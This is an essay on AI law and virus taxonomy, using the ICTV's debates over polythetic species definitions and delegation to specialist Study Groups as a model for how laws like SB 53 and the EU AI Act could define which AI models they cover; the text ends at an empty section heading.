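# Virus Species Definitions as a Model for Defining Which AI Models a Law Covers

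## What AI laws and virus taxonomists each have to define

A law on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to state which AI models it applies to. A covered model is an AI model to which the duties of a given law or order apply, whatever name the law uses for it. Most such laws identify covered models by one fixed number, usually the amount of computing used to train the model. Virus taxonomists, the biologists who sort viruses into species, have handled a similar problem differently. Their governing body, the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV), keeps a short general definition of a virus species. It leaves the criteria for telling species apart to panels of specialists called Study Groups, each responsible for one group of viruses.

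Could an AI law likewise define in general terms the kind of model it covers and leave the distinguishing criteria to specialists?

Virus taxonomy offers two separate ideas for AI laws. The first is a way of wording a definition. From 1991 to 2013 the ICTV officially defined a species as a polythetic class, whose members each have many of a defining set of properties, though no single property is required of all of them. The more familiar monothetic class is defined by one or more properties that every member must have and that together suffice for membership. For example, a rule that covers every model trained with more than a certain number of operations defines a monothetic class. The second idea is delegation, which means leaving the criteria to Study Groups. The ICTV dropped the polythetic wording in 2013 but kept the delegation, so a good record for delegation is not evidence for polythetic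 definitions.

A legislature could also adopt either idea alone. It could write a polythetic definition into a statute and give nobody the power to change it, or it could start with a plain number and let an agency revise it. One version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a "covered model" every year.

### Who carries the duties

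*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested around the time of that veto, describes the task of regulation as working out which entities must comply with which obligations. The usual tool is a threshold, a rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve than smaller banks do. Thresholds are meant to match duties to risk, so that a firm that poses little risk does not have to pay for compliance it cannot afford.

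California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its scope through nested definitions. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

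Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Only a large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks it finds in its internal use of its models. A company whose foundation models all stay below the computing line has none of these duties, however capable the models are. Even a frontier developer does not have to report incidents involving its models below the line, though the act encourages it to. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

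### Models, systems and training compute

An AI model is one part of the product that a person uses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day model as its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with its architecture, the specification of how to compute with those numbers. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. In 2023, ChatGPT was a system and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it. The system also includes the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's text and any database that the system searches while composing an answer.

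The boundary between model and system matters because different companies often make the model and the product built on it, and the European Union's AI Act gives them different obligations. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found far fewer definitions of models than of systems. They say that confusing the two has caused practical problems. For example, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. SB 53 also mixes the two terms. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "system", in words very close to the definition of an AI system used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The law's computing threshold probably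 limits the confusion, since developers train the model and not the interface around it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate it. They can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. Or they can work from the design of the model. For many large language models a good approximation is

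C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, so the number on which a legal duty turns is itself an estimate.

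Three more terms recur in arguments over scope. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its parameters, often to suit it to a particular use. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, called the parent, so that the new model gains some of the parent's abilities. A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do, such as how well it finds weaknesses in software.

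When the European Commission adds up a model's cumulative compute, it includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes the compute that went into the parent of a distilled model and the compute spent on evaluations. A distilled model may therefore be more capable than its total would suggest.

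One part of European law already resembles the arrangement in virus taxonomy. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which gives developers nothing to measure. The European Commission judged it infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that would qualify a model, so its guidelines instead give an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model can meet this criterion and still fall outside the definition. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, because transcription is a narrow task. The guidelines do not bind developers, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative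 reading of the Act.

### A virus and its species

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, belongs to the species *Betacoronavirus pandemicum*. The ICTV's *International Code of Virus Classification and Nomenclature* (2025) distinguishes an individual virus, which is "a physical entity", from a species taxon, which is "a category". (A taxon is a named group in a classification, at any level from species upwards.) SARS-CoV-2 has a genome, forms particles visible under an electron microscope, and makes people ill, whereas *Betacoronavirus pandemicum* is a category in which taxonomists place it.

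According to *Virus taxonomy and the ICTV* (Smith, Simmonds and Siddell, 2026), a major public database holds more than nine million entries for SARS-CoV-2, all assigned to a single species. That species also contains the SARS virus of 2002–2003 and many viruses from bats.

When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, under the provisional name 2019-nCoV, the Study Group for coronaviruses had to decide whether it belonged to a known species or required a new one. Gorbalenya, Baker and colleagues (2020) describe the decision in *The species Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus*. They added the new virus to a data set of 2,505 coronaviruses, measured how far it had diverged from the others, and found that it belonged to an existing species, which then had the name given in the paper's title. They compare the relation between these viruses and their species to the relation between individual people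 and *Homo sapiens*. The disease, its severity and the speed of its spread did not determine the classification. A virus that moves to a new host and acquires new properties stays in its original species.

The ICTV has since given every virus species a two-word name. The species that includes SARS-CoV-2 is now *Betacoronavirus pandemicum*, but the virus has kept its own name. In *The ICTV at Sixty Years*, Lefkowitz (2026) explains that discoverers name the virus, the ICTV names the species, the World Health Organization (WHO) names the disease, and scientists name variants such as Omicron in consultation with the WHO. A species name can change without affecting the virus name. The hepatitis C virus has had one name since its discovery, while its species has had five since 1991, most recently *Orthohepacivirus hominis*.

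Some virologists dislike such a strict separation between viruses and virus species. Simmonds (2024), in *A critique of the use of species and below-species taxonomic terms*, traces it to the virologist Marc van Regenmortel, who argued that viruses are real and virus species are constructions. On this view, a child can catch measles virus but not *Morbillivirus hominis*, because the species is a category. Simmonds, who sits on the ICTV's Executive Committee, points out that the rest of biology manages without this rule. A botanist may use *Quercus robur* for the whole species of oak or for a single tree. He adds that two-word species names have made the confusion worse, and recounts how an experienced hepatitis researcher, straight after hearing him explain the new system, took *Hepacivirus hominis* for the virus's new scientific name. Virologists also disagree about whether species are constructions.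 Gorbalenya and colleagues note that specialists on coronaviruses and their relatives regard those species as biological entities that genetic analysis can find.

The separation between things and the categories people assign them to fits AI law well, whatever its merits in virology. A trained model is a particular set of parameters stored on particular machines, while "covered model" is a category that a legislature creates. Changing the category's definition doesn't alter any model, just as renaming a species doesn't alter any virus. The comparison is limited because a developer can read the definition and design a model to fall outside it.

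### The ICTV and its Study Groups

Within the International Union of Microbiological Societies, the ICTV is one of the virology division's committees. It dates from 1966 and took its present name in 1975. Only the ICTV can create or change an official virus taxon, which is unusual in biology. A zoologist or botanist can establish a new species by publishing a description and a name. Anyone may submit a proposal to the ICTV. According to Smith and colleagues, the Executive Committee examines it with any relevant Study Groups, and then the full membership votes. The process usually takes nine to twelve months. The ICTV now recognises 17,554 virus species, up from 4,853 in 2018. The increase followed its decision to classify viruses known only from their genetic sequences.

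A Study Group is a panel of specialists, appointed under the ICTV, that sets and reviews the criteria for one group of viruses, typically a family. The 138 Study Groups attached to the ICTV's subcommittees, together with a newer group for bioinformatics, involve about 600 people. They mainly produce demarcation criteria, the published properties and cut-offs used to decide whether a virus belongs to an existing species or needs a new one. The ICTV requires in its Code only that several criteria distinguish a species from others, and offers examples such as host range, the disease a virus causes and the relatedness of genomes. Each Study Group chooses its own criteria, and those that work for coronaviruses may be useless for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Gorbalenya and colleagues stress that the groups choose their approaches independently.

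Taxonomists can tolerate some looseness in such a scheme. Smith and colleagues admit to considerable uncertainty about what virus species really are, but think the debate need not hold up the work. A virologist who disagrees with a classification can continue their research. But a company that misjudges whether its model is covered may be breaking the law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

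That difference affects the two ideas unequally. Drawing on the literature on legislative drafting, Sun and colleagues argue that a legal definition should state necessary and sufficient conditions, so that an official without technical training can tell from the text alone what the law covers. A polythetic definition almost inevitably fails that test, because it contains no necessary property to look for. But they also advise legislators to fix only the outer boundary in the statute and leave detailed classifications to secondary instruments, which regulators can revise as the technology changes. That advice favours delegation, provided the statutory boundary is clear enough for a developer to tell whether a model falls inside it.

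## Classes without a single defining property

Squares form a monothetic class because every square is a flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles, and any figure with all of those properties is a square. Hjørland (2006) notes in *Monothetic / polythetic classification* that philosophers also call this the Aristotelian way of defining a class.

The philosopher Morton Beckner described the alternative, a class whose members need not share any one property, in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959) and called it "polytypic". Taxonomists already used that word for something else and later replaced it with "polythetic", according to van Regenmortel's *Applying the species concept to plant viruses* (1989). The same article proposed the definition of a virus species that the ICTV adopted two years later.

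### Beckner's three conditions

Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Automatic Classification*, a textbook chapter on grouping documents by computer, quotes Beckner's conditions. Given some individuals and a list of properties, the group is polythetic if:

1. each individual has a large, but unspecified, number of the properties;
2. each property belongs to a large number of the individuals;
3. no property belongs to every individual.

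The table below follows van Rijsbergen's example of eight individuals and eight properties, labelled A to H.

| Individual | Properties it has |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, D |
| 4 | B, C, D |
| 5 | E, F, G |
| 6 | E, F, G |
| 7 | E, F, H |
| 8 | E, F, H |

Individuals 1 to 4 form a polythetic class. Each has three of the four properties A to D, and each property belongs to three of the four individuals. But individual 4 lacks A, individual 3 lacks B, individual 2 lacks C and individual 1 lacks D, so they have no property in common. Individuals 5 to 8 all have E and F, which together define a monothetic class. Also requiring G narrows that class to individuals 5 and 6, while requiring H instead narrows it to 7 and 8.

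*Classes, taxa and categories in hierarchical virus classification* (van Regenmortel, 2016) uses the same example, but its third condition is that no property is *necessarily* present in all members and absent from members of other classes. The word "necessarily" matters if individual 4 disappears. The remaining three all have A, so they no longer meet Beckner's third condition, although they have not changed. They can still meet van Regenmortel's, because a new member could lack A.

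Van Regenmortel's wording also allows all members of a class to share a property, provided that other classes have it too. The ICTV's *Comments to proposed modification to code rule 3.21 (defining virus species)* (2012) record a debate over whether to drop the polythetic wording, in which van Regenmortel accepted that all members of a species share the defining properties of their genus and family. A law could similarly require every covered model to be a general-purpose model and apply a polythetic test only within that group.

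Van Regenmortel thought that virus species needed this kind of definition because no single available property could define one. The shape of the virus particle is stable, but every species in a genus has the same shape, so it cannot distinguish them. Host range, mode of transmission and severity of disease can, but they often differ among members of one species, and a few mutations can alter any of them.

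### At least k of n properties

Beckner's conditions don't settle whether a ninth individual with only A and B belongs with individuals 1 to 4, because they describe a group that someone has already assembled and leave "large" undefined. The biologist Rolf Sattler gave an example with five properties, which Van Regenmortel borrowed in 1989, but had to add that it worked "provided four out of five is considered a large number".

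A developer cannot tell whether a model is covered if the number of properties it must have is unspecified. The simplest fix is an "at least k of n" rule, which lists n properties and includes anything that has k or more of them. With k = 3 and the list A to D, individuals 1 to 4 are included and the ninth is excluded.

The choice of k makes a large difference. Call each combination of properties that a thing might have a profile. Six yes-or-no properties allow 2^6 = 64 profiles. The number of profiles with exactly j properties is C(6, j), the number of ways of choosing j things from six, which runs 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 as j goes from zero to six. The number that qualify under a rule is the sum from k upwards:

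C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)

At k = 3 this gives 20 + 15 + 6 + 1 = 42 profiles, and at k = 4 it gives 15 + 6 + 1 = 22.

| k (of six properties) | Qualifying profiles (of 64) | Fewest properties that two members can share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore excludes nearly half of the profiles that had qualified. It also raises the number of properties that any two members must share, which is at least 2k − n whenever that number is positive. At k = 3, one member could have A, B and C while another has D, E and F, so they share nothing. At k = 4, any two members share at least two properties, though three members may still have no property common to all of them. At k = 6, every property is required and the class is monothetic.

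Among real things, some profiles are more common than others. Van Regenmortel describes the properties of a virus species as statistically covariant, meaning that they tend to occur together. If six properties covary strongly, most things have nearly all of them or nearly none, so k = 3 and k = 4 give almost the same members. If the properties are independent and each occurs in half of all things, almost a third of things have exactly three, and these belong to the class when k = 3 but not when k = 4. Anyone choosing k should therefore first look at how the properties are distributed.

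Choosing which properties to list takes as much care as choosing how many to require. *The Disjunctive Theory of Art* (Longworth and Scarantino, 2010) discusses the philosopher Berys Gaut's definition of art, which lists ten properties, such as beauty, expressing emotion and showing great skill. None is necessary, but various combinations are enough to make something art. The philosopher Aaron Meskin objected that adding "made on a Thursday" to the list would still satisfy Gaut's formal conditions. Longworth and Scarantino respond by requiring each property to make a difference to some combination that is enough for art. This rules out "made on a Thursday", because the day of the week makes no difference to people's existing idea of what counts as art.

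That test does not exclude arbitrary properties when a rule creates the class. Suppose a rule requires at least three of five properties: A, B, C, D and being made on a Thursday. A thing with only A and B from the first four qualifies if someone made it on a Thursday. The day makes a difference only because the rule includes it. A legislature would need an independent reason for each property on its list.

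### Family resemblance, fuzzy sets, scores and lists

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the things people call games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) describes two kinds of account based on this remark. In the first, a thing belongs to a class if it resembles certain model examples. But everything resembles everything else in some respect. Longworth and Scarantino repeat Noël Carroll's example of an alien carburettor, which resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell* in being a material object. The second kind, the cluster account, specifies which properties count. A polythetic class is a family resemblance class of this narrower kind.

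A polythetic class need not be vague. As Longworth and Scarantino point out, a rule that joins precise conditions with "or" is itself precise. If A to D are precise, a thing either has at least three of them or does not. The class becomes vague if a property is loosely worded, such as "severe disease", or if k is unspecified. Van Regenmortel described virus species as fuzzy sets with blurred boundaries. Membership in a fuzzy set is a matter of degree, so a thing might belong to degree 0.7. Andrew King and three colleagues on the ICTV's Executive Committee argued in the 2012 debate that only evidence could show whether the boundaries between species are blurred. They said that related species are clearly distinct in many virus families.

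In a weighted score, each property is worth a number of points, and anything whose total reaches a cut-off belongs to the class. The k-of-n rule is the special case in which every property is worth one point. Unequal weights can make a property necessary even if the definition doesn't say it is. For example, suppose the cut-off is four points, A is worth three, and B, C and D are worth one each. Nothing can then qualify without A. If A is instead worth four points, it is enough by itself.

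An either-or list, such as "A or B or C", is the k-of-n rule with k = 1. Any one of the listed properties is enough for membership, so two members may share none of them. Such a list does not meet Beckner's first condition, which requires each member to have a large number of the properties.

### Is every polythetic class really monothetic?

Meeting the description "at least three of A, B, C and D" is both necessary and sufficient for membership in the class it defines, which seems to make the class monothetic after all. In the 1990s the psychologist J. P. Sutcliffe made a broader objection. As Hjørland summarises it, the theory of polythetic classes is incoherent because words such as "class" and "membership" lose their meaning if the members have no property in common.

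King and colleagues made a related argument against the ICTV's definition. They concluded that species were not polythetic, because the definition required the members of a species to share a lineage and an ecological niche. Van Regenmortel replied in the ICTV debate that a variable distribution of properties is not itself a property that the members share. If it were, he argued, every polythetic class would be monothetic, "which is absurd".

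Van Regenmortel is right that the distribution of properties, such as three individuals out of four having A, is a fact about the group and not about any of its members. But "has at least three of A, B, C and D" is a fact about each individual, which anyone can check by examining that individual alone. Calling the conclusion absurd also assumes the point in dispute, since the objection is precisely that polythetic classes are monothetic. The reply is stronger when the required number of properties, k, is unspecified, because then nobody can state the condition that all the members supposedly meet, but a law that fixes k states that condition.

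Longworth and Scarantino defend a more modest distinction. They accept that an either-or definition gives a necessary and sufficient condition, though only in a "trivial sense". A classical definition also requires that condition to be a set of properties each of which is necessary. Written out in full, "at least three of four" is:

(A and B and C) or (A and B and D) or (A and C and D) or (B and C and D)

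None of the four properties appears in every bracket, so none is necessary. An official applying the rule would have to check for A, B, C and D even if someone gave the whole formula a name and called that the single defining property. A class is therefore polythetic relative to a chosen list of basic properties.

If a class requires at least three of four properties, a thing that has all four can lose any one and stay in the class, which could not happen if all four were required. A thing with exactly three drops out if it loses one, so fixing the required number, k, still produces a sharp boundary.

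Fixing k also resolves part of the drafting objection from Sun and colleagues, who want legal definitions to state necessary and sufficient conditions. A k-of-n rule with measurable properties can state such conditions, unlike the ICTV's wording, which left the number of properties unspecified. However, officials have to check several properties instead of one.

But the drafters must then choose k, and they must also choose a cut-off for any property that comes in degrees. Van Rijsbergen warns that the distinction between monothetic and polythetic is easy to draw for yes-or-no properties, but that for more complex ones the definitions are harder to apply and "rather arbitrary". A legislature that adopted six measured properties to avoid relying on one arbitrary number could have to defend six cut-offs and k.

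### Defining a class and identifying its members

To classify can mean to identify a single object or to sort many objects into groups. Van Rijsbergen calls the first task diagnosis and reserves "classification" for the second. The two tasks often call for different properties. For example, atomic number 79 defines gold, but as Van Regenmortel observed in 1989, it doesn't help anyone recognise a piece of metal as gold.

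A diagnostic marker is a single property that identifies members of a class already defined on other grounds. In 2004 Gibbs and colleagues reported one for the species *Tobacco mosaic virus*. All known genome sequences from the species contained a particular combination of 47 nucleotides, the chemical units of the genome, and no other species in the genus had it. Two years later Gibbs and Gibbs proposed that such a motif could define a species, which would make the species monothetic and the word "polythetic" unnecessary.

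Van Regenmortel objected that this reverses the order of work. To find out that a motif occurs in every member of a species and nowhere else, a researcher must already know which viruses are members, so taxonomists must first have established the species on other grounds. The same limit applies to DNA barcoding, which identifies organisms from a short stretch of their genome. It can assign a specimen to a recognised species, but van Regenmortel denies that it can establish new species among the many that nobody has yet sequenced or described.

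Taxonomists could define the species as all viruses that carry the motif, but only the earlier classification gives any reason to think that this class would match the species virologists had in mind. The definition would also exclude a virus that lacks the motif but otherwise resembles tobacco mosaic virus in its genome, hosts and symptoms. If virologists use the motif only as a marker, such a virus shows that the marker has failed, and they can look for a better one.

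Legislatures have more freedom, since a statute can create a class of covered models by stating a number. But if legislators intend the number to identify dangerous models, it is a marker for danger, and measuring its error rate requires another way of judging which models are dangerous.

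## The official definition of a virus species, 1991 to today

In the 1980s virologists disagreed about whether viruses had species. Animal virologists used the ordinary categories of species, genus and family, while plant virologists spoke only of "viruses" and "virus groups". When the ICTV's Plant Virus Subcommittee voted in 1984 on adopting the ordinary categories, half its members were in favour and half strongly opposed.

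Van Regenmortel set out the opponents' reasons for rejecting virus species in 1989. The best-known definition of a species, by the zoologist Ernst Mayr, described populations that breed among themselves and not with others. Many viruses multiply only by copying themselves, so the opponents concluded that the word "species" could not apply to them. They also feared that adopting species would bring Latin names. Van Regenmortel replied that Mayr had changed his definition in 1982 to cover organisms that reproduce without sex, by adding that a species occupies a specific niche in nature.

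Plant virologists had meanwhile been classifying viruses without a definition. Over about 15 years, two editors had commissioned standard descriptions of more than 300 plant viruses. They used their own common-sense guidelines to decide whether each newly reported virus was new or only a strain (variety) of a known one. Virologists widely accepted the results, and a former ICTV president thought most of the listed viruses could become official species without changes. Specialists can evidently maintain a useful classification without a general definition, at least where a mistake carries no legal penalty.

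The definition that the ICTV approved in 1981 described a species as a cluster of strains that share a set of stable properties. It was nearly monothetic, since the strains had to share the whole set. Van Regenmortel complained that it merely replaced one undefined term, "species", with another, "strain". A rival proposal from 1985 defined a species as a population that shares a pool of genes, but that definition does not suit viruses that multiply as clones.

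### The three parts of the 1991 definition

In 1991 the ICTV recognised species and adopted van Regenmortel's definition. Under it, a virus species is a polythetic class whose members form a "replicating lineage" and share a particular "ecological niche".

The first part allows a virus to lack some of the properties typical of its species and still belong to it. The second part requires common descent, so viruses that merely resemble each other do not form a species. The third part, which van Regenmortel took from Mayr, concerns which hosts and tissues a virus infects, what carries it between hosts, and what disease it causes.

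Van Regenmortel warned from the start that the definition would not help anyone decide whether a particular virus belonged to a particular species. It only explained what the word "species" meant, and virologists needed separate criteria to identify the members of each species. Many people expected the definition to do both, and van Regenmortel later blamed that misunderstanding for the long argument that followed. Developers and courts will use a law's definition of a covered model to decide whether it includes a particular model, so that definition has to settle individual cases, which van Regenmortel said the species definition could not do.

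### The proposal to drop "polythetic"

In 2006, Gibbs and Gibbs proposed deleting the word "polythetic" from the definition and keeping the rest. Their main evidence, the motif that marks *Tobacco mosaic virus*, came from a study of the whole genus, *A type of nucleotide motif that distinguishes tobamovirus species more efficiently* (2004). In it, Gibbs, Armstrong and Gibbs compared the complete genomes of 48 viruses and sorted them into at least twelve species clusters. They looked for sequences unique to each cluster, but these were sparse and mostly one nucleotide long. A short stretch of the gene for the enzyme that copies the genome did distinguish the species. In this stretch, they report, sites that are the same throughout the genus alternate with sites that vary, and each species has its own combination.

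The study supports van Regenmortel's objection that taxonomists need a classification before they can identify a marker, because the researchers found the clusters before the motifs. But they found the clusters by comparing genome sequences, without using a varied list of hosts and symptoms. That counts against the view that taxonomists can recognise species only through a combination of biological properties.

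The ICTV did not approve the change, and in 2011 it turned down a different definition. In July 2012 four members of its Executive Committee, Andrew King, Mike Adams, Elliot Lefkowitz and Eric Carstens, proposed another. Under their definition, the viruses in a species would form a monophyletic group with properties that "can be distinguished" from other species' properties by "multiple criteria". A monophyletic group consists of a common ancestor and all its descendants.

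### Lineage and mutation in the 2012 dispute

According to the ICTV's record of the debate, King and colleagues first argued that species could not be polythetic under the 1991 definition's own terms, because it required every member of a species to share a lineage and a niche.

Van Regenmortel accepted that the members of a species share a lineage and a niche, though a "nonuniform and changeable" one. He denied that this made the class monothetic, because "polythetic" referred to the variable properties that distinguish one species from another. Sharing a lineage does not distinguish a species from a genus, whose members also share one. However, King and colleagues were right about the logic of the wording, because all members of a species, and no other viruses, descend from that species' particular ancestor.

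Their point gives little help in drawing boundaries, though, because a taxonomist must first decide at which ancestor a species begins, and descent alone does not determine that. King and colleagues called "replicating lineage" meaningless because all living organisms are thought to belong to one lineage. Van Regenmortel correctly answered that "monophyletic" was no better, since strains and genera can also be monophyletic. Simmonds, Hendrickson and colleagues (2026), in *Virus community views on the possible extension of virus taxonomic assignments*, confirm that the present definition sets no threshold of genetic similarity separating one species from another.

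Van Regenmortel argued for the polythetic wording because mutations easily change properties such as host range. If taxonomists required one of these properties for membership, a small genetic change could put a virus outside its species.

King and colleagues replied that this confused individual viruses with the strains and isolates (viruses obtained from a particular source) that taxonomists classify. Strains and isolates are whole populations. Any population of viruses contains mutants, but variation inside a population does not show that it differs from another. They said that in practice all the isolates of a species share many properties. They added that if the boundaries between species were blurred, virologists would find many intermediate strains, and they had found little sign of them.

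This reply fails for host range. King and colleagues themselves mentioned swine vesicular disease virus, a strain adapted to pigs that belonged to the species *Human enterovirus B*. This whole population infects a different host from its relatives.

Van Regenmortel's argument does not hold for overall genetic similarity. The genome of tobacco mosaic virus has 6,395 nucleotides, so ten mutations alter less than 0.2 per cent of it, even if one of them lets the virus infect a new host. Taxonomists can therefore require a certain degree of similarity from every member of a species without excluding viruses over a few mutations. Similarly, a little fine-tuning can change what an AI model does while adding almost nothing to its training compute. Stable properties like genetic similarity and training compute are convenient for rules, but they may not be the properties people care about.

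That was van Regenmortel's other objection to relying on sequences. In a later exchange, he compared it to classifying car engines and calling the result a classification of cars (van Regenmortel, 2017, *Comment on "50 years of the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses"*). Adrian Gibbs, who co-wrote the 2006 proposal, answered that a genome is not a single part or character. It contains thousands of sites, including regions inherited unchanged from a common ancestor. This is a good reason to use genomes to trace descent, but it does not show that a virus's hosts or the disease it causes can be inferred from its genome, which van Regenmortel thought was rarely possible.

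### Niche, guidance and "multiple criteria"

King and colleagues had a stronger case against "ecological niche". Cucumber mosaic virus infects plants from more than 85 families, yet all its isolates belong to one species. Host range is also hard to determine reliably. When taxonomists used the host as a main criterion, they created separate species for very similar coronaviruses of geese, pheasants, pigeons and turkeys. Van Regenmortel said biologists had defined "niche" perfectly well, but conceded that a virus's niche is highly variable and often fits its descent poorly. Such a property could be one item on a polythetic list, but the 1991 definition required it of every species.

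The two sides also wanted different things from a definition. King and colleagues wanted a working rule that required anyone proposing a new species to show how it differed from related species and provide evidence of its descent. Van Regenmortel insisted that neither definition could guide that work, because each only explained the general concept. Neither definition specifies where to draw a boundary between species, but the new one is in plainer language and at least specifies what kind of evidence a proposal needs.

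The plainer wording was less precise. Jens Kuhn, a member of several Study Groups, pointed out that "multiple criteria" does not mean the same as "polythetic". Suppose a Study Group requires every member of a species to infect tomatoes and to have a genome at least 80 per cent similar to that of a reference virus. Both criteria are compulsory, so the class is monothetic. The phrase "multiple criteria" does not specify whether a virus must meet all of them, most of them or any one of them. King and colleagues included it because, like van Regenmortel, they wanted to stop people from creating species on the basis of a single criterion. But a virus can still be excluded from a species under this wording because it lacks one of the usual properties.

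Bert Rima objected that "can be distinguished" was undefined and might allow hundreds of new species based on small differences in sequence. Frederick Murphy, a former ICTV president, found the definition so vague that it would fit strains as well as species.

Murphy was the only commenter to attack delegation itself. Leaving the criteria to a Study Group "can only lead to problems", Murphy wrote, because people could omit or downgrade the criteria that did not suit them. "Splitters", who prefer many narrow species, might give every isolate its own species, while "lumpers", who prefer a few broad ones, might reduce important pathogens to strains within larger species.

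Van Regenmortel did not share this objection. His counter-proposal replaced "polythetic class" with the synonym "cluster class" and still let Study Groups establish species, as long as they always combined several criteria and published them. So the main dispute was over wording, and both sides took delegation for granted.

### Why the ICTV abolished the species *Poliovirus*

King and colleagues used poliovirus to explain what monophyly requires. Polioviruses once had their own species. Evidence then showed that they were a branch within another species, *Enterovirus C*, and could exchange genetic material with its other members.

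If *Poliovirus* had remained separate, *Enterovirus C* would have contained a common ancestor and only some of its descendants, so it would not have been monophyletic. *Poliovirus* could not become a species inside *Enterovirus C* either, because species are the lowest level of the classification. The ICTV therefore abolished *Poliovirus* and moved its members into an enlarged *Enterovirus C*.

These two rules excluded the old arrangement but did not require a merger. Splitting *Enterovirus C* into several smaller monophyletic species, one of them for the polioviruses, would also have satisfied both rules. The obstacle to splitting is that when viruses swap parts of their genomes, different parts have different ancestries, so small groups may not be monophyletic. King and colleagues gave this reason for not dividing influenza viruses into more species.

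The enlarged species is now called *Enterovirus coxsackiepol*. According to Smith and colleagues, it contains the three polioviruses, which can damage the nervous system, as well as coxsackievirus A1 and enterovirus C95, which do not. A doctor can therefore no longer tell from the species whether a virus can cause polio, which is the kind of loss Murphy feared from lumpers.

Taxonomists have not applied monophyly everywhere. *Virus classification* (2018) gives the example of louping ill virus, which infects sheep and grouse in upland Britain. It lies within the branch formed by tick-borne encephalitis virus, just as the polioviruses lay within *Enterovirus C*, but it was still classified as a separate species because its hosts, geographical range and disease are different. *Cowpox virus* (2017) reports that the members of the species of that name have no common ancestor that is theirs alone.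 The ICTV would have to divide them into at least five groups to make each group monophyletic.

### The vote of 2013 and the present Code

Everyone in the ICTV's record of comments opposed the change except the four proposers. Van Regenmortel and 13 other senior virologists also argued for the old definition in *Virus species polemics* (2013). Six of the 14 were Life Members of the ICTV, an honour for past contributions. The ICTV's members nevertheless approved the new definition in 2013 by 45 votes to 21, with two abstentions.

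Van Regenmortel noted that only 41 per cent of eligible voters had voted, and complained that a fast-track procedure had shortened the time for objections. The opposition was unusual. *Recently agreed changes to the Statutes of the International Committee on Taxonomy* (Adams, Lefkowitz and colleagues, 2014) reports that changes to the ICTV's Statutes passed unanimously with about the same turnout.

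The current definition, Rule 3.19 of the Code that the ICTV issued in March 2025, has two sentences. The first describes a species taxon as "a category at the lowest taxonomic level" of the ICTV's hierarchy. This partly answers van Regenmortel's complaint that the word "group" confused an abstract category with the physical viruses in it. The second sentence defines a "biological species" in almost the same words as in 2013, as a monophyletic group that can be distinguished from other species by multiple criteria.

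Under a comment attached to the rule, the criteria that separate species within a genus "shall be established by the appropriate ICTV Study Group". Study Groups may use criteria beyond the examples in the comment, but they should publish their criteria in the ICTV's reference work on viruses, the *ICTV Report*, and review them periodically.

The comment also states that evidence of descent greatly helps a proposal for a new species but "is not an absolute requirement". In 2012, King and colleagues called a proper analysis of descent a fundamental requirement. The ICTV has thus kept monophyly in the definition but now requires less proof of it.

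The March 2025 Code was still in force in August 2026. The ICTV is considering a proposal for an optional rank below species, which could give the polioviruses official taxa of their own again. The new rank would not change the definition of a species. Simmonds and colleagues report a November 2025 survey of 746 Study Group members. Of the 240 who replied, 72 per cent wanted the ICTV to classify viruses below the species level, about six times as many as were against. The Executive Committee was due to discuss the proposal in November 2026, and the members will have to vote on any change it approves.

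### How much the wording mattered

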